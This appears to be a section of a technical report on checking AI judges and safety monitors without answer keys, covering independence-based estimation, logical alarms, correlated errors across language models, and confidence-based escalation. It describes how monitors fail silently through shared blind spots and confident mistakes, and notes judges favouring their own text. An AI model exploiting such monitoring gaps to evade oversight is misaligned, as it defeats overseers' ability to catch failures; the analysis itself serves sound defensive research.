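| Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | Flag | 1,700 |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | 1,300 |
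| Flag | Pass | Flag | 1,300 |
| Pass | Flag | Flag | 600 |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | 700 |
| Pass | Flag | Pass | 1,400 |
| Pass | Pass | Flag | 1,400 |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 1,600 |

Each judge flags half the cases. Judges 1 and 2 flag 30% of the cases in common, as do judges 1 and 3, so the covariance of each pair is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Judges 2 and 3 flag 23% in common, so their covariance is −0.02.

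To find the prevalence, the method also needs the third central moment, T. For each case, take each judge's vote (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass), subtract that judge's flag rate, and multiply the three results. T is the average of these products, which is 0.005 here. Under independence, T equals P(1 − P)(1 − 2P) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃. Combining this with the covariances removes the unknown accuracies and leaves

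P = ½ × (1 ± T / √(4C + T²))

In this example, 4C is 4 × 0.05 × 0.05 × (−0.02) = −0.0002 and T² is 0.000025, so the number under the square root is −0.000175. This makes the prevalence a complex number, but a share of cases must be a real number, so the judges' errors on these cases can't have been independent. Majority voting doesn't reveal this. Its estimates are that 49% of the cases are bad and that the judges are between 73% and 88% accurate.

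Chance can also produce a negative covariance. With 100 cases instead of 10,000, a covariance of −0.02 would be well within random variation, so the alarm would be weak evidence of how the judges will behave on other cases.

Corrada-Emmanuel lists four ways in which the method can fail visibly:

1. The equations have no solution. This happens, for example, if exactly one of the three covariances is zero.
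2. The solutions contain complex numbers, as above.
3. The solutions lie outside the range from 0 to 1. If T were 0.02 in the example, the prevalence would be −21% or 121%.
4. The solutions contain a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction. The true prevalence among 10,000 cases must be a whole number divided by 10,000, so an irrational estimate can't be exactly right.

The fourth is an alarm that never goes off when the errors in the sample are exactly independent. But real samples almost never meet that standard, so the alarm goes off nearly every time and is of little practical use. Even judges with nothing in common will make slightly correlated errors by chance, and Corrada-Emmanuel's experiments never produced an exactly independent test.

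Corrada-Emmanuel did use it to find a mistake in an earlier method by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell. Their formula for independent judges contained a square root that would rarely simplify, because they assumed that the rate at which two judges are both wrong equals the product of their overall error rates. That doesn't follow from the judges' errors being independent within good cases and within bad ones. Suppose 2% of cases are bad, and two judges each get half the bad cases and 1% of the good ones wrong, independently within each group. Multiplying their overall error rates gives about 4 joint errors in 10,000 cases, but the true average is about 51, because both judges are wrong much more often on bad cases.

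### Experiments and blind spots

Corrada-Emmanuel tested the method on three datasets, looking for trios of classifiers with nearly independent errors. The adult dataset is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the mushroom dataset is used to predict whether a mushroom is edible, and twonorm is synthetic. Each experiment trained three classifiers on separate sets of 200 labelled items and kept the rest for testing. Each classifier also had its own three features, so that the classifiers had as little in common as possible. A single run tried 300 ways of dividing up the features, with ten rounds of training and testing for each.

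The method then used the votes on the remaining items to reject trios that gave impossible answers. Nearly independent trios seemed easier to find in the adult and twonorm data than in the mushroom data. Some of the surviving estimates were within about 1% of the truth. Twonorm gave the best results, probably because its features are independent. But a lack of alarms was not a reliable sign of accuracy, because in the individual evaluations that Corrada-Emmanuel selected as most promising, the adult estimates were worse than the mushroom ones, even though impossible answers were less of a problem in the adult data.

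Another filter required the prevalence and a judge's two rates to together reproduce that judge's flag rate, a condition that holds however correlated the judges are. Corrada-Emmanuel measured how far each estimate was from meeting this condition and compared that distance with the true error correlation. The trend was suggestive but not conclusive. It is also unclear what the distances measured, because any exact solution of the independence equations already meets the condition.

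The method is most fragile when one of the judges is barely better than chance. Corrada-Emmanuel calls these cases blind spots and shows that a small correlation between judges causes a larger error in the estimates as the judge's accuracy approaches chance. For example, suppose half the cases are bad, judges 1 and 2 are right 90% of the time, and a shared source of error adds 0.01 to the covariance of judges 1 and 3. If judge 3 is also right 90% of the time, the method estimates judge 1's accuracy at 91%. If judge 3 is right only 55% of the time, that estimate rises to 99%. The method raises no alarm in either case, because both results are possible.

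### Three judges and one misleading cue

Judges can also share errors in a way that the method can't detect at all. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the scores of several language models, describes evidence that such judges over-reward answers with a confident tone. Suppose three models grade 10,000 answers, half of them wrong, and each model flags an answer if it sounds hesitant. Each reads the tone correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. The tone matches the truth 70% of the time, and all the errors are equally common in both directions.

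A judge gives the right verdict either by reading a truthful cue correctly or by misreading a misleading one. Its accuracy is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, or 66%. But the method reports 90%, because the votes have exactly the same pattern as those of three independent judges who really are 90% accurate:

| | Independent judges | Judges sharing a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 7,300 | 7,300 |
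| Split votes | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Unanimous but wrong | 10 | 2,194 |
| True accuracy of each judge | 90% | 66% |
| Accuracy the method reports | 90% | 90% |

All eight counters are the same in both columns, so no calculation on them could distinguish the two situations. The judges' errors are independent given the *tone*, and the method cannot distinguish tone from truth. Its estimate of 90% correctly measures how well the judges read tone.

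Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a similar limit for two models that each judge a claim and its opposite. If both models accept one claim and reject the other, their verdicts look the same whether both are right or both are wrong. More unlabelled verdicts can't distinguish the two cases without some assumption about which claim is true.

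The same problem arises if three monitors with otherwise independent errors all miss the new kind of bad case that the degraded monitor missed in the running example. The method would still report a prevalence of 2% and a hit rate of 90% for each monitor, when the true values are 4% and 45.5%.

The error is worse if only two of the monitors have this blind spot and the third catches 90% of the new bad cases. The method still gives a perfectly consistent answer, but it treats the new cases as good because this makes the votes fit. Its estimate of the third monitor's false-alarm rate therefore rises from 1% to 2.8%. An operator who trusted this result might replace the only monitor that catches the new bad cases.

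Someone could detect the shared cue by checking a few verdicts against the correct answers. In a random sample of 20 unanimous verdicts, the chance of finding no mistakes would be less than 0.1% if the judges shared the cue, but about 97% if they were independent.

### Programs written separately

The usual way to get independent errors is to have different people or companies build the judges. Software engineers relied on this idea in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions on many inputs and assuming that matching outputs were correct.

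Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption behind this. (Leveson is the engineer who later criticised Perrow's account of accidents.) They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a separate program they had good reason to trust.

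The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. In one particularly bad pair, with a program from each university, one program failed 2,297 times and the other 936. Independent failures would have coincided about twice, but theirs coincided 325 times.

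About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders relative to the point where the angle is measured. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that programs share faults because some parts of a problem are harder than others, or because testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They didn't think the specification was to blame.

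The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence suggest, not that it is useless. Still, separate development was not enough to make the failures independent in this experiment.

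### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have more in common than those students, since their makers train them on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

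Kim and colleagues also showed that this distorts grading. When one model graded the others' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree, so measuring shared errors on such questions requires a different method. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) recorded whether each of nine models from seven families was right or wrong on each item, then calculated the correlation between every pair of models. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

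The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

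Some of these errors may not be real, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. Judges can also err on the same items simply because those items are hard. To account for this, Kohli simulated judges who were independent within each of three difficulty levels. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 13.5% when ten levels were used.

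The most correlated pairs were models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, about the same as that of the judges in the shared-cue example. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Gorbett and colleagues found lower but still positive correlations in 15 models with publicly available weights. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the correlation between two models' errors on false claims averaged 0.25. Even a correlation this low matters when errors are rare. If two judges each accept 10% of false claims, they would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent, but about 3.3% if their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

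They also tested whether choosing models from different families helps, using classifiers trained on the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

These studies mostly used older models, but there is little sign that better models solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge, called a decision model. The correlations remained with each vendor's higher-tier models. Its data couldn't separate the possible causes, which included similar training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top grades.

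Dawid and Skene's method does not reliably correct for shared errors. On Kohli's main dataset, it chose the right answer 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote, though it did slightly better on another dataset. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate how often two models accept the same false claim. On film reviews, its estimate was too low for most pairs of models.

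*CARE* tries to model the hidden influences that judges share, and Kohli says it reduces errors in combined scores by up to 25%. But such a method presumably still needs some reason to treat one hidden influence as quality and another as bias, since the two can't be told apart from votes alone. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* instead drops the independence assumption and tries only to prove that at least one judge falls below a chosen standard.

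## What disagreement between judges proves without assuming independence

A single disagreement between two judges proves only that at least one of them made a mistake, but enough disagreement can prove that at least one falls below a set standard, however much their mistakes usually overlap. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj use this to build an alarm in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. The operator sets a standard for all the judges, such as being right about more than half of the good items and more than half of the bad ones. The alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would let every judge meet the standard.

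### Counting without an answer key

The simplest version needs only each judge's totals. Suppose that two judges sort the same 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable, and that each must be right about more than half of each kind. Let A be the unknown number of truly acceptable answers and r the number that a judge marks acceptable. Two limits follow from the standard:

- The judge must recognise more than half of the acceptable answers, so r is greater than A/2.
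- The judge must wrongly accept fewer than half of the unacceptable ones, so r is less than A + (100 − A)/2.

Rearranging these gives

2r − 100 < A < 2r

A judge who marks 80 answers acceptable can therefore meet the standard only if A is at least 61, and one who marks 20 acceptable can meet it only if A is at most 39. No value of A meets both conditions, so at least one judge fails the standard, whatever the correct answers are. If the first judge marks 60 instead of 80, both could meet the standard for any A from 21 to 39, so there is no alarm. In practice, a program tries every value of A from 0 to 100 and raises the alarm only if all of them fail.

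A stricter standard makes the alarm more sensitive. If each judge must be more than 90% accurate on both kinds of answer, then by the same algebra the alarm goes off when the totals differ by at least 10 in 100, apart from rounding. With a 50% standard, the totals must differ by at least 50 in 100.

One judge's totals can never set off the alarm without outside information. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the example of a judge who labels ten items, answering "a" four times and "b" six times. Three numbers make up an evaluation of this judge: how many items are truly "a", how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the true "b" items the judge got right. Before anyone sees the judge's answers, 286 combinations of these numbers are possible. The totals show that the judge can't have been right about more than four "a" items or six "b" items, which leaves 210 combinations.

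The counts in an evaluation must also be consistent with each other. If three of the four "a" answers and one of the six "b" answers are right, the other five "b" answers belong to items that are truly "a". That makes eight true "a" items, so an evaluation that combines these counts of right answers with seven true "a" items is impossible. This condition leaves 35 evaluations, one for each combination of right "a" answers (zero to four) and right "b" answers (zero to six). They still range from every answer being right to every answer being wrong.

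### Three models grading arithmetic

The 2024 paper tested the alarm on three language models that graded 281 answers to arithmetic problems by a fourth model, PaLM 2. The standard was again more than 50% on each kind of answer. The researchers had the correct answers, so it is possible to compare what the totals allow with how the models really did:

| Grader | Answers marked wrong | Number of truly wrong answers that would let it pass | Wrong answers it caught | Right answers it accepted |
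|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 12 to 281 | 136 of 237 | 34 of 44 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 0 to 53 | 26 of 237 | 43 of 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 188 to 281 | 211 of 237 | 21 of 44 |

The ranges for Mistral and GPT-4 don't overlap, so this pair set off the alarm. Both were below the standard. Mistral caught only 11% of the wrong answers, and GPT-4 accepted slightly less than half of the right ones. The alarm did not go off for the other two pairs, although each also contained a failing grader. Claude and Mistral could both have passed if between 12 and 53 of the answers had been wrong, and the alarm could not rule this out.

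Outside information about the number of wrong answers would help. An operator who knew that PaLM 2 had made at least 54 mistakes could conclude that Mistral was below the standard from its total alone. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* suggests using this information when it is available.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, use the same inequality in the other direction. They assume that earlier tests have established a model's minimum accuracies, and use these to estimate how common something is, such as toxic comments. If a model is at least 90% accurate on both toxic and harmless comments and flags 30% of all comments, between 22% and 33% must be toxic. If the minimum accuracy were 50%, the range would be 0% to 60%. If no share of toxic comments fits the data, this is a self-alarm, because at least one of the assumed minimum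 accuracies must be wrong.

These ranges hold however strongly the models' errors depend on one another, but the operator has to supply the models' minimum accuracies. Chen and colleagues prove that without these minimums, the verdicts are consistent with any share of toxic comments from 0% to 100%, even if toxic comments are known to attract at least as many flags as harmless ones. In a toxicity task with three models, they roughly halved the width of the range by tracking which model gave each verdict and using each model's own accuracy figures, instead of just counting votes.

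Relying on totals discards even more information. If one judge accepts only the first 50 of 100 answers and another accepts only the last 50, they disagree on every answer but have identical totals. An alarm based on totals would not go off, because those totals are consistent with both judges being perfect if A is 50. Comparing the verdicts one by one shows that the judges made 100 errors between them, since one of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so they can't both be more than 50% accurate. The 2024 paper derives an equation for comparing pairs in this way but uses only the totals in its demonstration.

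The documentation for NTQR, a software package that implements the alarm, says that the alarm detects failures imperfectly. It also says that with three judges the alarm will go off as long as one of them is behaving correctly. This second claim is too optimistic, because three judges could each accept 50 answers, with one right about everything and the other two wrong about everything, and their totals would not set off the alarm.

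### Does the alarm give false positives?

Corrada-Emmanuel says the alarms have no false positives. The logic supports this, but a later demonstration shows that the calculation can still go wrong. It used 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two models' answers and choose the better one or call a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors. One of the two preferred the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. The other preferred the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

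There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct answers among three labels. Corrada-Emmanuel tried them all and reported that the alarm would go off for any required accuracy above about 46% on each label. That figure must be too low, because there is a possible answer key under which both graders are right at least two-thirds of the time on every label:

| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
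|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Grader 1's choices | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, correct | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Grader 2's choices | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Of these, correct | 4 | 15 | 3 |

Under this key, Grader 1 wrongly called six items ties. The first answer was better on one of them, and the second was better on the other five. Grader 2 wrongly preferred the second answer on two items where the first was better and on one tie. This key is consistent with all the counts, so they would not justify an alarm if the required accuracy were 50% or 60%. Checking the other keys shows that the totals justify an alarm only when the required accuracy is more than two-thirds.

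The mistake is probably in this one calculation, since the same counting rule reproduces the three-label examples in NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*. An alarm set at 50% would have been correct about the graders, because one of them matched the human experts on only about 14% of the ties. But reaching that conclusion requires the experts' answers, which the method is meant to do without.

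The counts also have to be correct. Two versions of the MT-Bench demonstration differ on which totals belong to GPT-4 and which to the benchmark's authors. This discrepancy doesn't affect the alarm, which treats all judges alike, but a miscounted total could cause a false alarm or prevent a real one.

The alarm also assumes that each question has a right answer, which is harder to check. MT-Bench's human experts agree with one another about 80% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of them must have error rates that add up to at least 20%, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. But some pairs of answers may be equally good in different ways, in which case neither expert has made a mistake. The alarm can't distinguish this kind of disagreement from poor judging. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests, as a reporting standard, that researchers who build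 an answer key from experts' votes state the highest accuracy that the experts' disagreements allow.

Even a justified alarm concerns only the items the judges have already graded. Predicting how they will do on later items requires assumptions about how those items compare with the old ones. The demonstrations are also small and use older models. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* describes the package as suitable only for research and education, and as a complement to other safety tools.

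### A second monitor in the running example

The degraded monitor in the running example, which still raises 278 alarms but misses more than half of the 400 bad cases, gives a more realistic test. A second monitor without the blind spot, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 456 of the same 10,000 cases. A 50% standard for both kinds of case would be useless here, since the totals would have to differ by 5,000. Bad cases are rare, so it makes more sense to set separate limits for hits and false alarms:

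| Standard for both monitors | Bad cases if the first monitor meets it | Bad cases if the second monitor meets it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate above 50%, false-alarm rate below 2% | 80 to 555 | 262 to 911 | Silent |
| Hit rate above 80%, false-alarm rate below 2% | 80 to 347 | 262 to 569 | Silent |
| Hit rate above 80%, false-alarm rate below 1.1% | 170 to 347 | 350 to 569 | Alarm |

The disagreement in the last row proves, without any labels, that at least one monitor has fallen below the standard. The first monitor's own output couldn't reveal this failure. But the proof works only if the operator sets the false-alarm limit barely above the rate a healthy monitor achieves, and a limit of 2% would hide the problem.

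The alarm also doesn't show which monitor is at fault. The first may be missing bad cases, or the second may be flagging too many good ones. To find out, the operator needs the correct answers for some cases, and those on which the monitors disagree are a good place to start. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) points out that the cases on which two models agree don't affect which is more accurate, because they add the same number of correct verdicts to both. If two monitors disagree on 40 cases, and the first is right about 30 and the second about the other 10, the first has 20 more correct verdicts overall.

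This shortcut can fail for other measures. When bad cases are rare, people often use the F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of alarms that are right. Suppose two monitors judge ten cases, four of them bad. They disagree on three cases, which only the first monitor flags, and one of those three is bad. Both monitors flag three of the other seven cases. If those three shared flags are right, the second monitor has the higher F1 score, 86% to 80%. If all three are wrong, the first has the higher score, 20% to 0%. Labelling only the disagreements therefore can't show which monitor has the higher F1 score, because the answer also depends on cases where they agreed.

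### When the judges agree

Disagreement can prove that a judge has failed, but agreement on independent questions can't prove that any judge is reliable. If all the judges give the same verdicts, one possible answer key makes them all perfect, so an alarm that requires any standard short of perfection won't go off, even though another possible key makes them all wrong on every question.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that language models can agree closely without matching human judgement. They compared scores from 42 model judges with human scores on two benchmarks covering eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% as high as people's agreement with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a verifiable answer.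 Combining the judges' scores didn't help on the subjective criteria, because the combined scores moved towards the judges' shared view rather than the human one.

*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* recommends using enough judges that a few failing is more likely than all failing at once. This helps less when the judges are similar. The nine models Kohli studied were worth only about two independent votes, so a larger panel could still agree on a wrong answer.

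Agreement can reveal a mistake if the questions are logically linked. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of these is true. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, even if we don't know which it is. The share of pairs of claims on which this happens is a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

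The minimum can be far below the true rate. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, which proves a shared error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers look exactly like correct ones. The check establishes a rate of at least 6%, while the true rate is 10%.

After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer "yes", Gorbett and colleagues found that the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers, depending on the test. The check assumes nothing about how the models' errors are related, but it needs questions with a clear logical opposite, which many safety judgements lack. It also works least well on models that seldom contradict themselves. Training a model to answer opposite questions consistently can bring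 the minimum error it can prove close to zero, even though the model still accepts false claims.

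## Whether language-model judges know when they are wrong

A language-model judge whose verdicts are consistent and match those of other judges may still give some sign that a verdict is doubtful. If that sign were reliable, an operator could use it to find many of the judge's mistakes without a second judge or an answer key.

A language-model judge receives instructions, the material to grade and a list of allowed verdicts, such as "answer A is better" and "answer B is better". Operators can measure its confidence in a verdict in three main ways:

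- They can ask for it. The judge writes a number, such as 80%, beside its verdict.
- They can read it off the model's calculations. A language model writes in small units called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of the token for the chosen verdict serves as the confidence.
- They can ask several times, changing the wording or the order of the answers, and see how often the verdicts agree.

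Whichever measure they use, they can set a threshold below which the judge abstains and leaves the case to a person or another judge.

A useful confidence score is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It is also lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones, and the AUC measures how well it separates the two, as with the sepsis scores. A judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find mistakes. A judge that reports 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one has an AUC of 1 but is badly calibrated. Rescaling can fix the second judge's calibration, but it can't make the first judge's confidence useful for finding mistakes, because every verdict has the same score.

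### How well confidence predicts mistakes

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better answer in pairs of chatbot responses and compared its choices with people's. The model's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at predicting which choices would match, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance). Its token probabilities reached 0.64. Both measures also overstated the judge's accuracy, typically by about 22 percentage points.

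Newer judges do much better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 16 other judges. GPT-6's stated probabilities had an AUC of 0.89 on ordinary preferences between answers, 0.91 on JudgeBench (a set of hard questions in areas such as maths and coding), and 0.83 on whether supplied evidence supported an answer. JEV, a far cheaper judge that returns probabilities and no text, did about as well on the preference and evidence tasks but reached only 0.75 on JudgeBench. Part of the improvement since 2024 may come from the choice of tasks, because many of these questions have a definite answer.

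A judge with a high AUC can still make confident mistakes. When GPT-6 was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 3.5% of the ordinary preferences and 2.0% of the JudgeBench questions, but those verdicts accounted for 41% and 25% of its mistakes on the two tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made 53% and 68% of its mistakes at that level of confidence. An operator who rechecked only the verdicts below 90% confidence would have missed more than half of Gemini's mistakes.

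It isn't clear whether asking a judge for its confidence or reading its token probabilities works better in general. In a test on 490 pairs of answers, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that stated probabilities were off by an average of 12 points and token probabilities by 27. Jung and colleagues' AUCs would suggest the opposite ranking. When the judge stated about a 69% chance that the first answer was better, that answer was better only 46% of the time.

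How well a model's confidence tracks its correctness also depends on the setting. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, reviews a study by Li, Krishnan and Padman of reasoning models under attack over several turns of conversation. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was just 0.07.

### Asking more than once

An operator learns little from repeating a question if the model always gives the same answer. Li and colleagues sent 96 repeated requests to JEV, and no verdict changed. Rewording the instructions changed four of 48 verdicts.

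Reversing the order of the two answers was more informative. Of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, JEV was right in both orders on 259 and changed its verdict on 39. It was wrong in both orders on the other 52, so the check missed most of its mistakes. Across JudgeBench and the ordinary preferences, JEV's original confidence was below 90% on 92 of the 95 pairs where its verdict changed, so the check mostly identified verdicts that already had low confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, had confidence of at least 90% in about half of its reversals. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUC from 0.82 to 0.91.

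Jung and colleagues varied the prompt with a more elaborate method they call simulated annotators. They asked the model each question five times, each time after five examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the probabilities. This raised GPT-4's AUC from 0.64 to 0.72 and more than halved its calibration error. They attribute the improvement to simulating diverse human preferences, but the AUC still rose to 0.71 when they assigned the preferences in the examples at random. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from simply varying the prompt.

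### Confidence on unfamiliar tasks

Operators can rescale a judge's confidence using labelled cases, but the correction may not suit a new task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight small models to state the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summaries. They fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another, for 448 combinations of judge and tasks. These were the results of three of their methods:

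| Correction | Combinations in which it made confidence less accurate |
|---|---|
| Two adjustable numbers, fitted on the old task | 34% |
| One adjustable number, fitted on the old task | 13% |
| One adjustable number, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | 9% |

The simpler correction transferred fairly well, and 16 local labels improved it a little more. The two-number version did worse on four stronger models, where it was harmful in 55% of cases. Each result rests on only 24 test answers, so the comparisons are noisy.

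Even the one-number correction can make a judge's probabilities worse. Li and colleagues fitted one for JEV on each of three tasks. The best correction made JEV's probabilities more extreme on ordinary preferences and less extreme on the other two tasks. On fresh cases from the same tasks, the corrections improved the probabilities for one task and worsened them for two, probably because the samples used to fit them were small.

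Unlabelled cases can't guarantee that a judge's confidence will be corrected, for the same reason that they can't establish a monitor's hit rate. Afrin and Shihab prove that any correction relying on unlabelled cases can leave the judge's confidence off by at least 25 points.

The most worrying results come from tasks where the judge has no reference text to check an answer against. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general responses of this kind and asked whether they contained false claims. The judges agreed with the human labels on 53.5% to 56% of them, close to guessing, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's AUC was 0.498, meaning that the judge's confidence was about as high on its mistakes as on its correct verdicts, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

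Judges can also be unreliable when people use them to measure how well a model resists attacks. Attacks often produce strange, garbled text, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports consistently low AUCs for judges separating harmful from harmless outputs across different attacks. It also reports no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings for one of the attacked models, Llama 3.1 8B. These AUCs concern the harm scores rather than the judges' confidence, but a threshold on such a score would be hard to trust.

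### Accepting some verdicts and escalating the rest

Jung and colleagues' main contribution was a way to choose a confidence threshold with a guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts agree with people. The operator picks a target, such as 90% agreement, and collects a few hundred cases with human answers. The method starts with a very strict threshold and gradually relaxes it. At each step, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the rate of disagreement among the verdicts the threshold accepts. For a 90% target, it stops when the bound exceeds 10% and uses the previous threshold.

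With a 10% chance of error allowed for the whole procedure, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements with people | Upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 4 (4%) | 7.8% |
| 90% | 200 | 12 (6%) | 8.8% |
| 80% | 300 | 27 (9%) | 11.5% |

The operator would use the 90% threshold. The 80% threshold also met the target on these cases, but that could have been luck. The guarantee holds with any measure of confidence, though a poor measure makes the judge abstain more often.

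Jung and colleagues arranged three models in a cascade to save money. Mistral 7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 took the cases Mistral was unsure about, and GPT-4 took what remained. If GPT-4 was unsure, the system gave no verdict. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade gave a verdict on 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials, each with a different random split of the data. GPT-4 gave fewer than a fifth of the verdicts.

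Taking the judge's confidence at face value gave no such protection. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a rule that accepted every GPT-4 verdict with at least 85% confidence. On two of four datasets, the rule missed the same target in every trial.

The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and the cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time. More severe violations cause more failures. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied similar thresholds to small models that choose among fixed options, then changed the topics, the options or how often each option was correct. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. The error rate exceeded 10% in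 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the thresholds used the model's highest probability, and in 3 to 5 when they used a learned score combining several signs of uncertainty.

Li and colleagues built a two-step cascade in which JEV judged first and passed doubtful cases to a stronger model. When that model was GPT-5.6 Sol, they chose a threshold of 70% using 96 labelled pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. On fresh cases, the cascade was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on ordinary preferences but 4.8 points less accurate on JudgeBench. The small mixed sample had not shown that JudgeBench's harder questions needed a stricter threshold.

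They then fixed the procedure in advance and tried it on two new sets of questions, using 100 local labels for each and a rule that allowed for sampling error. The cascade had the same accuracy as GPT-6, 90.2%, whereas JEV alone scored 76.1%. But it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost. Sending most pairs to GPT-6 seems right on unfamiliar questions, but they needed labels to find out how little to trust JEV.

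### Mistakes that confidence doesn't reveal

A cascade sends a case to a stronger judge only when the first judge's confidence is low, so it can't correct the first judge's confident mistakes. Elaborate writing can make a judge confident in a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested this using 500 prompts with right and wrong answers in several styles. When the right answer was the more elaborate one, JEV was wrong on 1.5% of the pairs it judged with at least 90% confidence. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, this rose to 7.9%. GPT-6 was much less affected, losing less than two points of overall accuracy compared with pairs in matching styles. A threshold of 99% would have caught most of JEV's confident mistakes, but it would have sent 76% of these pairs to the stronger judge.

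Judges can also favour their own writing. Zhang cites Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), who found that language models recognise and prefer text they produced themselves. Asking the judge again with different wording or order probably won't expose this bias, since the judge is likely to show the same preference each time.

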